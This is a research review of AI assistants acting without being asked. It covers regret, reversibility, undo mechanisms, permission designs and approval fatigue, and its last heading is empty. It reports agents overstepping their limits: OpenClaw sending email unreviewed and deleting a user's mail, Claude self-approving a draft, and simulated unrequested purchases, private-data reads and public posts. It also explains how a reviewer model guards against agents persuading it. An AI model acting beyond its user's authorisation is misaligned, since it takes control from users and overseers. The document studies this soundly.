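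Carroll and colleagues are more cautious. An employer knows someone's age and salary but not what their spouse has saved or whether they expect an inheritance. Sorting employees by age and salary gives each group a better default, but people within a group still differ, so the planner faces the original choice again within each group. An assistant has far more information than an employer, but digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers often did little better than a guess about people in general, so a default that looks personal may be a group default. If people stay with defaults partly because they take them as advice, they may also find a default harder to turn down when an assistant says "I chose this for you" than when it comes on a standard form.

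Sunstein has also asked people about a bolder use of personal predictions, which he calls *predictive shopping*. In his example, an online bookseller that knows a customer's tastes sends them books it expects them to want and charges their card. The customer can return any book for a refund and leave the program at any time. In a nationally representative American survey he described in 2014, about four in ten people said they would sign up, and about three in ten approved of the bookseller enrolling them without asking.

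Most people didn't want the service even with their consent, and even fewer accepted it without consent. The question was hypothetical, and people may feel differently now that assistants can shop for them. But a bookseller that tried this would probably greatly overestimate approval if it judged by its own sales records. Returning a book means finding a box and going to the post office, so many people who disapproved would keep the book, and the company would record a sale.

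### What an assistant's actions lack

The research on defaults was possible because defaults are public and treat large groups alike. The company Madrian and Shea studied enrolled everyone hired after a certain date on the same terms, so they could compare those employees with people hired just before and discover that the 3% default contribution rate led some of them to save less than they otherwise would have. Two decades later, Choi and colleagues could show that the benefits of automatic enrollment were smaller than economists had believed. Employees, unions and lawmakers can read such findings and argue for a different default. Getting the default right matters more now that American law requires most new 401(k) plans to enroll employees automatically.

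An assistant might cancel one user's newspaper subscription and another's storage plan, for reasons that depend on each person's mail. Each user sees at most their own case. They have no announced rule to object to, and there is no obvious comparison group of similar people whom the assistant left alone. A harmful pattern could continue for a long time before anyone compared the cases. Only the developer has all the records, and it might have little reason to check them.

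Frequent decisions are also harder to review. A new employee faces one pension default and has years to reconsider it. An assistant that makes 20 small decisions a week gives its user 20 things to check, and people too busy to check one default are unlikely to keep up. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 74% of employees earning less than $20,000 were at the full default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The low earners gained the most from enrollment and were also the most likely to keep the rate and fund the company picked.

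## Do people regret what was done for them, and does undoing help?

Psychologists have mostly studied regret over people's own decisions. They have found that a bad outcome tends to seem worse, at least at first, when it comes from changing something than from leaving it alone. A decision made by someone else can be easier to live with, but people still want to decide for themselves and will give up money to do so. An undo button helps only if the user notices the action in time and nobody else has relied on it, and many actions have effects that can't be reversed.

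### Regret for acting and for not acting

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors, Paul and George. Paul thought about moving his money to another company's shares but left it where it was. George moved his. Each then found he would have been $1,200 better off doing the opposite. When asked who felt more regret, 92% of people picked George. Psychologists call this the *action effect*.

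One explanation is that people compare what happened with what would normally have happened, and it is easier to imagine George leaving his shares alone than Paul moving his. Feldman and Albarracín (2016) found that people associated more regret with acting than with not acting when the social norm was not to act, and that a different norm could weaken or reverse the effect. In *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023) gave Iranian participants similar stories about money, jobs, courses and parties. Participants expected more regret from the person who acted only when acting meant switching away from an existing arrangement. If both characters started with no shares or no job, there was no clear difference. Canceling a subscription is the kind of action people expect to regret more, because it changes an existing arrangement.

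The effect may be weaker than the 92% suggests, because Kahneman and Tversky made people choose between the two investors. *How Elicitation Procedure Shapes Beliefs About Others' Affective Responses* (Evangelidis and Gunadi, 2024) reports seven experiments in which most people no longer attributed stronger feelings to the person who acted once they could answer that both felt the same. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*, a summary from Evangelidis's university, notes that participants judged other people's feelings, not their own.

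Over a lifetime, people often regret what they didn't do. In 1994, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the action and the failure to act that they most regretted from the past week and from their whole lives, and to say which troubled them more for each period. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, asked 2,600 visitors at a Chicago science museum much the same questions.

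| Share more troubled by something they did | Recent regrets | Lifetime regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and Medvec, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
| Richardson and Gilovich, 2,600 people | 58% | 51% |

Regrets about actions were less dominant over a lifetime in both studies, but the shift was far smaller at the museum. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were children, who have had less time to regret missed chances. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Siu Kit Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three gave similar but weaker results, while the one that asked people about their own regrets showed no such pattern. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* found that people listed more failures to act than actions among their life regrets, but regretted their actions slightly more intensely. It found no sign that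 this changed with time.

Regrets about acting also feel different from regrets about not acting. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, in *Varieties of regret*, found that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets about not acting are largely wistful and don't trouble people much. An assistant that wrongly cancels a newspaper may therefore get an angry message the same week, while one that lets a forgotten subscription renew for eight months probably won't. A developer who learns from complaints will hear more about mistaken actions than about missed ones, and could make the assistant too cautious.

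### When somebody else decides

Regret usually involves the thought that one should have chosen differently. If an assistant cancels a newspaper subscription unasked, the user may be angry or disappointed, but they can regret only having trusted the assistant, because they didn't choose the cancellation. Yeung found that people felt more responsible for their actions than for their failures to act. If responsibility is part of what makes actions painful, an action should hurt less when someone else takes it. But the user can still compare the cancellation with what would normally have happened. They can easily imagine the newspaper still arriving, and the cancellation stands out because assistants normally wait for instructions.

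In 2004, Simona Botti and Sheena Iyengar studied how satisfied people are with choices others make for them. In one experiment, people tasted yogurts with either appealing or unappealing flavors, and either chose their yogurt or were assigned one. The choosers were more satisfied when the flavors were appealing but less satisfied when they were unappealing, apparently because people who hadn't chosen didn't hold themselves responsible for a bad result. Yet people preferred to choose in both situations.

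With Kristina Orfali, Botti and Iyengar later compared interviews with American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had generally made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt, but were still reluctant to say that someone else should have decided. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of deciding. The researchers also ran experiments with imaginary cases, in which people again felt worse after making the decision themselves.

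Some users might therefore be glad to have an assistant choose between bad options, such as which of two useful services to drop when money is short. But the French parents knew a doctor was deciding, and doctors there had a recognized role in such decisions. The people in the yogurt experiment also knew they weren't choosing. A user who finds out about a cancellation two weeks later had thought the decision was still theirs, so these studies are weaker evidence of how that user will feel.

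### What people give up to keep control

Economists have measured how much people value control even when it doesn't improve the result. In a 2014 experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, participants could win money by betting on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who would get it right, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

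Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested this differently the same year. Their participants could either make a decision about a risky project or let another player make it. The researchers found the point at which each participant was indifferent between the two. They then turned each option's possible payoffs into a lottery, with no decision to make, and asked the same participants what each lottery was worth to them. Participants valued the lottery based on handing over the decision about 17% more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to decide for themselves.

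If the range from the quiz experiment applied to a $40 saving, deciding whether to cancel would be worth about $3 to $6 to the user, which may outweigh the trouble of answering a question. But the participants were making a few fresh decisions in a laboratory, and someone with 30 unread notifications might pay to make one fewer. The experiments also varied who would decide, not whether the person knew, and losing a decision without being told may bother people more than handing it over.

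### When an AI did it

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing how users feel about an assistant's own actions. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and planning a schedule, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

When asked to draft and send an email to a professor, OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. Their trust averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 or more for the others, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. That wish averaged 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, a task with higher stakes in which the agent only reported its findings. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people may react less to the stakes than to whether an action is irreversible and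 visible to others. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't separate those causes.

They call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized, even though it did the job well. The email is an imperfect example because the students had told the agent to send it. One student acknowledged this but still thought a person should have reviewed the email first. The email also got the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the discomfort may have come from the email itself. The schedule task is closer to an unrequested action because OpenClaw saved a file that nobody had asked for, and 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them. The file was harmless and the schedule useful, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file.

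Other experiments measure whom outsiders blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45, even though the user hadn't asked for the hacking. Earlier results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less when both it and a human had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also describes the "moral crumple zone", meaning that excessive responsibility can fall on the nearest human operator.

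People may also blame themselves for relying on an AI. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) asked participants to explain their regret after a new employee took advice from either an AI or a human expert. Expressions of regret were more common when the employee had chosen the AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who judged someone for following advice shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. If an assistant sends a clumsy message to a user's boss, the user can't count on the boss to blame the assistant.

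### Choices people can take back

An undo option lets users reverse what an assistant did if they dislike it, but having that option can also make people less content with what they have. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some had several days to swap the prints, while for others the choice was final. Only one student who could swap asked to, yet students whose choice was final later preferred the print they kept more strongly than those who could swap. Another group of students had predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference.

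The main comparison involved only 25 students. They also knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another experiment, using art posters, in which students learned only after choosing whether they could exchange their poster. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while students who could exchange theirs did not. When Gilbert and Ebert described this experiment to 89 other students, 66% wanted to be in the group that could exchange their posters.

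Their explanation is that people look for the good side of things they can't change and keep evaluating things they can. *Reversible decisions* (2013) supports this with three studies of what comes to mind after a final choice. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, reports that research has consistently linked reversible decisions to less satisfaction and more regret. There may be exceptions, since in *Reversibility* (2020), Ang, Liu and Davvetas found the drop in satisfaction for choices based on quality but asked whether it holds for every kind of choice. No one seems to have run a large preregistered replication of the original experiments, which would be useful because few students took part in them.

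This research doesn't justify removing undo. If users come to like what they can't change, an assistant that acts irreversibly might get better satisfaction ratings than one that offers undo, but those ratings wouldn't show that it had chosen well, because users would come to like its mistakes too. The students had also made their own choices, whereas undo may be the only say a user gets in an unrequested action. The research does give developers a reason to make undo simple and to avoid reminding users about it repeatedly. For example, asking "Still happy with this?" every morning for a month would make a user keep reconsidering a $40 subscription.

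### What can be restored

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: those with no effect on the outside world, and those that are *restorable*, *compensable*, *hard to recover* or *irreversible*. Reversing a restorable action leaves no trace of it. Reversing a compensable one leaves the person in a position they accept as equivalent, at a limited cost known in advance. An action is hard to recover if reversing it depends on another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

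Everyday actions fit these classes roughly as follows, though the details of each case can change the answer:

| Action | Usual class | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file | Restorable | Move it back | Nothing, if nobody needed it meanwhile |
| Cancel a booking | Compensable, at best | Book again | A higher price, or no seats left |
| Pay a store | Compensable, at best | Ask for a refund | A fee, a delay or a refusal |
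| Send money to a person | Hard to recover | Ask for it back | The whole loss, if they refuse |
| Send a message | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Disclose a secret | Irreversible | Limit the damage | Other people know it |

Waghmare and Sufi say a change can be exactly undone only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A canceled newspaper subscription can fail the last two conditions. The assistant can record the old price, but only the publisher can offer it again, and the publisher has already acted on the cancellation. Resubscribing is also a purchase, and assistants such as Muse are supposed to ask before buying anything. So an assistant might be able to cancel a subscription without approval but need approval to undo its mistake.

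The name of an action doesn't always reveal its class. Reopening a closed browser tab, for example, doesn't always bring back an unsaved draft, so an assistant that treats closing tabs as harmless could lose its user's work. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored a draft from an editor that allows formatting. Because Waghmare and Sufi tested the browsers in different ways, their results don't show which one is safer in general.

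People can also disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools available to agents, and marked 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the 536 tools, again with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. Another 67 put the tool in a more serious class, and six put it in a less serious one. An assistant with permission to do "anything reversible" would therefore behave quite differently depending on which classification it used.

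### Snapshots, compensating actions and delays

Engineers have three main ways to make an assistant's actions reversible. They can save a *snapshot* of the earlier state, plan a *compensating action* that offsets the original one, or delay the action so that there is nothing to undo yet.

Snapshots suit files, databases and other things the user controls, and they can also cover the assistant's own memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's whole long-term memory whenever it changes, so that a user can ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier version. This would help if the assistant had wrongly noted that its user doesn't care about local news, but it wouldn't restore the newspaper, because the system doesn't undo effects on outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise notes that developers can always return an agent's working context to an earlier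 point but can reverse the outside effects of only some actions.

An assistant can also undo too much. If it restores its memory to the moment before it canceled the newspaper, it may look at the same bank records and cancel it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and surroundings together but keeps information from the earlier attempt. A consumer assistant would similarly need to remember that the user reversed the cancellation.

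Compensating actions are an older idea from databases. A program that books a flight, a hotel and a car records how to cancel each one, and if the car booking fails, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the work. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, which a separate undo agent uses to reverse them. But canceling the hotel may incur a fee, as canceling Jason Yeh's unwanted dinner reservation did.

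Of the three, only a delay works for messages and secrets. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, and pressing undo stops it from leaving. A veto window does the same for an unrequested action, and because it gives the user a chance to catch mistakes, the assistant doesn't need to be as sure. The delay has to suit the user, though. Thirty seconds is enough for someone who spots a typo just after pressing "send", but useless to someone who doesn't know that their assistant is about to write to their landlord.

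Few existing systems offer much ability to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory included any way to roll something back. Ways to undo outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still. Better snapshots might not reduce approval requests much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which agents did ordinary tasks under rules that required approval before riskier actions. Saving a copy first would have removed one of 1,904 approval requests. They counted only additions to files, so other kinds of snapshot might remove more, but a snapshot can't replace approval for an email or a payment.

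### When the undo comes too late

Most ways of undoing an action have a deadline, and the user has to notice the mistake before it passes. A mail service may empty its trash after 30 days, a store stops accepting returns, and a storage provider deletes a former customer's files. Someone who cancels their own storage plan knows they did it, but if an assistant cancels it and mentions this only in a weekly summary, they may not find out until they look for their family photos. Summer Yue could stop OpenClaw's deletions only because she noticed them as they happened.

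People who notice a mistake don't always reverse it. Gilbert and Ebert argue that stores can afford to accept returns because most dissatisfied customers never bring anything back, and that stores add conditions, such as requiring the original tags, that make returns less likely. An assistant's undo could fail in the same way if it leads to a provider's phone line. It would help more people if the assistant reversed the action itself and told them beforehand what it couldn't restore. To find out whether undo worked, a developer would have to count how many mistakes users reversed, not how many actions had an undo button.

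Undoing an agent's action can also do new damage if other changes have been made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else add to it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, but left the file alone when they were on the same line, so a person would have to resolve the conflict. They got a similar result with a database, where undoing the agent's change restored the earlier state but deleted an entry someone had added since.

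In everyday life, the later change is usually something another person did because they thought the assistant's action was final. Suppose an assistant declines a wedding invitation because its user's calendar shows a work trip, and the couple give the seat to a cousin. A week later the user discovers the mistake and writes that they would love to come after all. The calendar is easy to correct, but the couple now have to find another chair or disappoint someone, and the user has to explain why they said no.

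## What will users accept, and can permission settings capture it?

People generally like an assistant that notices things and makes suggestions, but many don't want it to act alone. Permission settings should turn these preferences into limits the assistant must follow. But when people write the rules themselves, they mostly tell the assistant to ask each time, and then approve much of what it proposes.

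### Attitudes toward unrequested help

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to different levels of initiative from AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted mild paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. They did not always see such action as reducing their autonomy, so feeling less in control can't be their only reason for resisting it. So developers can't tell whether an assistant oversteps just by asking users if they feel in control.

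*From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a companion study in which 272 participants most often chose to delegate part of a task, rather than all or none of it. Students gave similar answers in a survey that Pochampally and colleagues used to recruit for their OpenClaw experiment. Of 64 students, 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% wanted to delegate fully.

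Studies of people using proactive assistants are small, and most of the assistants only made suggestions. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that draws on sensor data. Of its 20 users, 75% said its help wasn't intrusive and the rest were neutral. Some liked getting discounts and price comparisons, especially for expensive products. Users found other versions more intrusive when those versions helped too often or at irrelevant moments. Some also found an assistant less useful when it asked whether they needed help instead of giving them the information.

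Timing mattered a lot in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a study in which 16 people explored a data dashboard with an assistant called SpotMe. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe reviewed the last half minute of screen activity, speech and cursor movements, and decided whether to stay silent, offer help or give it. Most participants thought it generally stepped in at appropriate moments. But one felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded to a half-formed thought, while another wanted it to think further ahead. A single setting for more or less help wouldn't have satisfied both.

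*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) asked 12 people how an assistant should help when a social media feed becomes repetitive. Nine preferred one that spoke up after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in an assistant that waited for them to press a button, and one said that an assistant commenting after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder". They wanted more initiative when idly browsing and less when concentrating. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 graduate students for two weeks and found that they accepted or negotiated many of a planning assistant's suggestions, but that the assistant was sometimes rigid and sometimes spoke too soon or promised too much.

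People who let an AI agent act for them are often pleased with the results but unhappy about having to supervise it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw by what mattered to the writer and whether they got it. Writers got what they cared about in 68% of posts about how well the agent did its work, but in only 35% of posts about the money and effort it took, and 11% of posts about risk. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and someone who writes about risk has probably just been alarmed by something. Still, the pattern suggests that many users want control but find it tiring to exercise.

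### Three permission designs

Suppose the assistant has found the $40 subscription and decided to cancel it. The software around it must first determine whether to allow the cancellation, which it can do in three main ways.

With an *approval prompt for every action*, the software pauses the assistant, describes the cancellation, and waits for the user to allow or deny it. The user sees every action, but also has to respond to prompts about harmless steps such as searching the inbox.

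With *review by a second model*, another AI model checks each proposed action first. It lets some through and stops or refers the others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent:

1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the review.
2. For everything else, the reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs toward blocking.
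3. If it says to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still objects, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which computing job they mean, the reviewer should block the cancellation. It would presumably also block an agent from canceling a newspaper subscription without being asked.

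With *standing permissions by type of consequence*, the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, separately for actions that would spend money, send something, delete something or read private data. The software works out which types an action belongs to and applies the strictest matching rule. A cancellation may match none of these types, so the software needs a default rule for unmatched actions. If the designer sets that default to "allow", the assistant can make such a cancellation without asking the user.

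Commercial products mix these designs, sometimes in ways users can't see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. It found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. When set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve any in advance. These products change quickly, though, and in October Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps.

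### Yan's experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three designs in August. The 113 participants were American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight or adding travel insurance for $12.

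One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model had already reviewed the actions and approved eight, so participants decided on only the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

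| | Approve every action | Second model reviews | Standing permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing permissions blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They blocked about 14.5 points less than review by a second model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group. Standing permissions cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but setting the rules took time, so the overall time saving was too small to rule out chance. It would probably grow over weeks of use, because people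 set the rules only once.

The rules gave little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions the assistant carried out in this group, 15 were permitted by an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

One reason to choose "ask" is that the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the lounge pass that nobody requested, but also the ride to the airport. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private data and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what the assistant would try to read, so they may have thought it prudent to keep the decision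 open.

The experiment has important limits. It has a single author, and participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day with no real money, messages or files at stake. Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-permission group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between standing permissions and approving every action was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result, but only 16 of those people used standing permissions. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules makes people approve more.

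### What does an approval mean?

In Yan's experiment, an overreach action is one that the task didn't call for. But once a user has looked at a proposed action and agreed to it, the assistant has authority to carry it out. If the user wanted the help, it is a mistake to count the approval as a failure of protection. If they tapped "allow" without thinking, the assistant got permission without the user having much of a say. The approval rates for the seven actions are some evidence of which happened.

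| Unrequested action | Approve every action | Second model reviews | Standing permissions, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
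| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

In the group that saw every action, 88% approved the airport call but only 21% approved the public post. At most about a fifth can therefore have been approving everything without reading, and most were telling the actions apart. The call was free and might have saved them a wasted trip, so its high approval rate suggests that they welcomed the unrequested help. About two-thirds of the group turned down the insurance, which cost money.

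The same reasoning allows for more careless approval under standing permissions, where nearly half of the people the assistant asked approved even the public post. People with a "never" rule didn't see the prompt, so those who answered were a more willing group, but this explains only part of the difference. When actions that a rule blocked or allowed automatically are also counted, the assistant carried out 60% of the overreach under standing permissions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

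Participants may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed their own rules. Writing the rules may also have left them less cautious. They don't seem to have rushed, since they took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight in the group that approved every action. Yan did not collect reasons for individual approvals, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

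Participants also contradicted answers they had given before the simulated day about similar unrequested actions. Under standing permissions, the assistant asked about 56 actions of a kind that the participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24. The details may have changed their minds. For example, someone who objects in general to an assistant reading bank records might allow it for planning a travel budget. Or participants may have found it harder to refuse a specific, reasonable-sounding offer. In that case, their earlier answers would be the better guide to what they endorse.

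In tests by Zhang and colleagues, assistants that consulted the user overstepped less often. The simulated user in those tests refused every unauthorized proposal, whereas real people in the experiment above accepted between 40% and 67%, depending on the design.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer many permission prompts can stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work in Claude Code and secretly replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only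 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", or trusted the agent, or cared less because the project wasn't theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions.

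The same company's data suggest that people do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it explains the agent's goal, and there are fewer plans to read. This is another reason for a consumer assistant to group its proposals, for example in a monthly list of subscriptions to cancel, with enough detail for the user to notice that one of them is the newspaper.

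An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is better at detecting danger than at detecting what someone wants. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far in trying to help. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize overwriting its history. Few people would call canceling a newspaper dangerous, so a reviewer that checks mainly for danger might allow it. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the users, but they approved nearly half of them.

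### How permission grows with experience

People who keep using a programming agent tend to give it more freedom. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more when something seems unusual. They seem to shift from approving each step to watching the agent work and stopping it when necessary.

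This looks like earned trust, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been adjusting the product because they preferred a more independent agent. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it, so that mainly satisfied users stayed long enough to become experienced.

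Programmers can often recover an earlier version of their code, and someone watching a 40-minute session has time to step in. But an assistant can cancel a subscription in seconds while its user is asleep. A household user who copied the programmers' habits would give up approval without gaining a useful chance to interrupt.

Even programmers may grant more access than they realize. Anthropic found in June that nearly half of active users had written a standing permission for the commands Claude runs on their computer. Most of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python. In practice, that is much the same as letting it do anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic now ignores these broad rules when automatic review is on.

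### Letting users choose the level of initiative

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent does more by itself at each step. It argues that developers should deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, separately from how capable the agent is. For example, an assistant able to cancel every unused subscription might still have to leave each decision to its user.

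But a single permission level for the whole assistant would fit people badly. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study strongly wanted OpenClaw to ask before it emailed a professor, but much less so before it searched files or compared internship offers. The researchers therefore suggest settings for each type of action, such as always asking before sending email and never asking before a file search. They warn that with too many settings, people may give up and choose something far too strict or far too loose.

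The spending category in Yan's experiment covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so even the type of action can be too coarse a basis for a rule. A rule could depend instead on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover and estimating how often "ask" would interrupt them. Someone might switch from "ask" to "never" for private data after seeing that "ask" would mean deciding each time whether the assistant may read their messages.

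The level a user chooses also has to limit what the assistant can do. SpotMe's users could limit how much initiative it took and turn off kinds of help they didn't want. The software included these limits in the model's instructions, then separately checked the model's decisions and overrode any that exceeded them. If the limits are only in the instructions, the agent can lose them, as OpenClaw apparently did while working through Summer Yue's inbox.

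### Widening authority as trust grows

Several researchers want assistants to earn authority through good work, as new employees usually do. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) lists "permission ladders" among the mechanisms worth developing, along with limits on interruptions and explanations of why an agent is stepping in now. In Yan's version, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could suggest a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for new recipients. The rule would take effect only after the user confirmed it.

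Confirmation matters because a run of approvals is poor evidence of trust. Suppose an assistant could stop asking about cancellations once its user had approved 20 in a row. A user who approved 97% of prompts at random, without reading them, would have about a 54% chance of approving the first 20, so the assistant would gain this authority most easily from inattentive users.

Software that widens permissions by itself makes this worse. Two of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but don't let the user prevent or reverse the update. Only six clearly let people change or revoke permissions later. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how delegation can expand through habit alone, as users stop checking intermediate steps and the agent relies more on its own past inferences.

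A better test of trust would use answers the user has thought about. The assistant could occasionally ask which of its past proposals the user now regrets approving, and lose authority over any kind of action the user repeatedly regrets. Good judgment about music services would not give it authority over newspapers or storage plans. Permissions could also expire after a few months unless renewed, which would protect users who had forgotten what they allowed.

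### Reports after the fact

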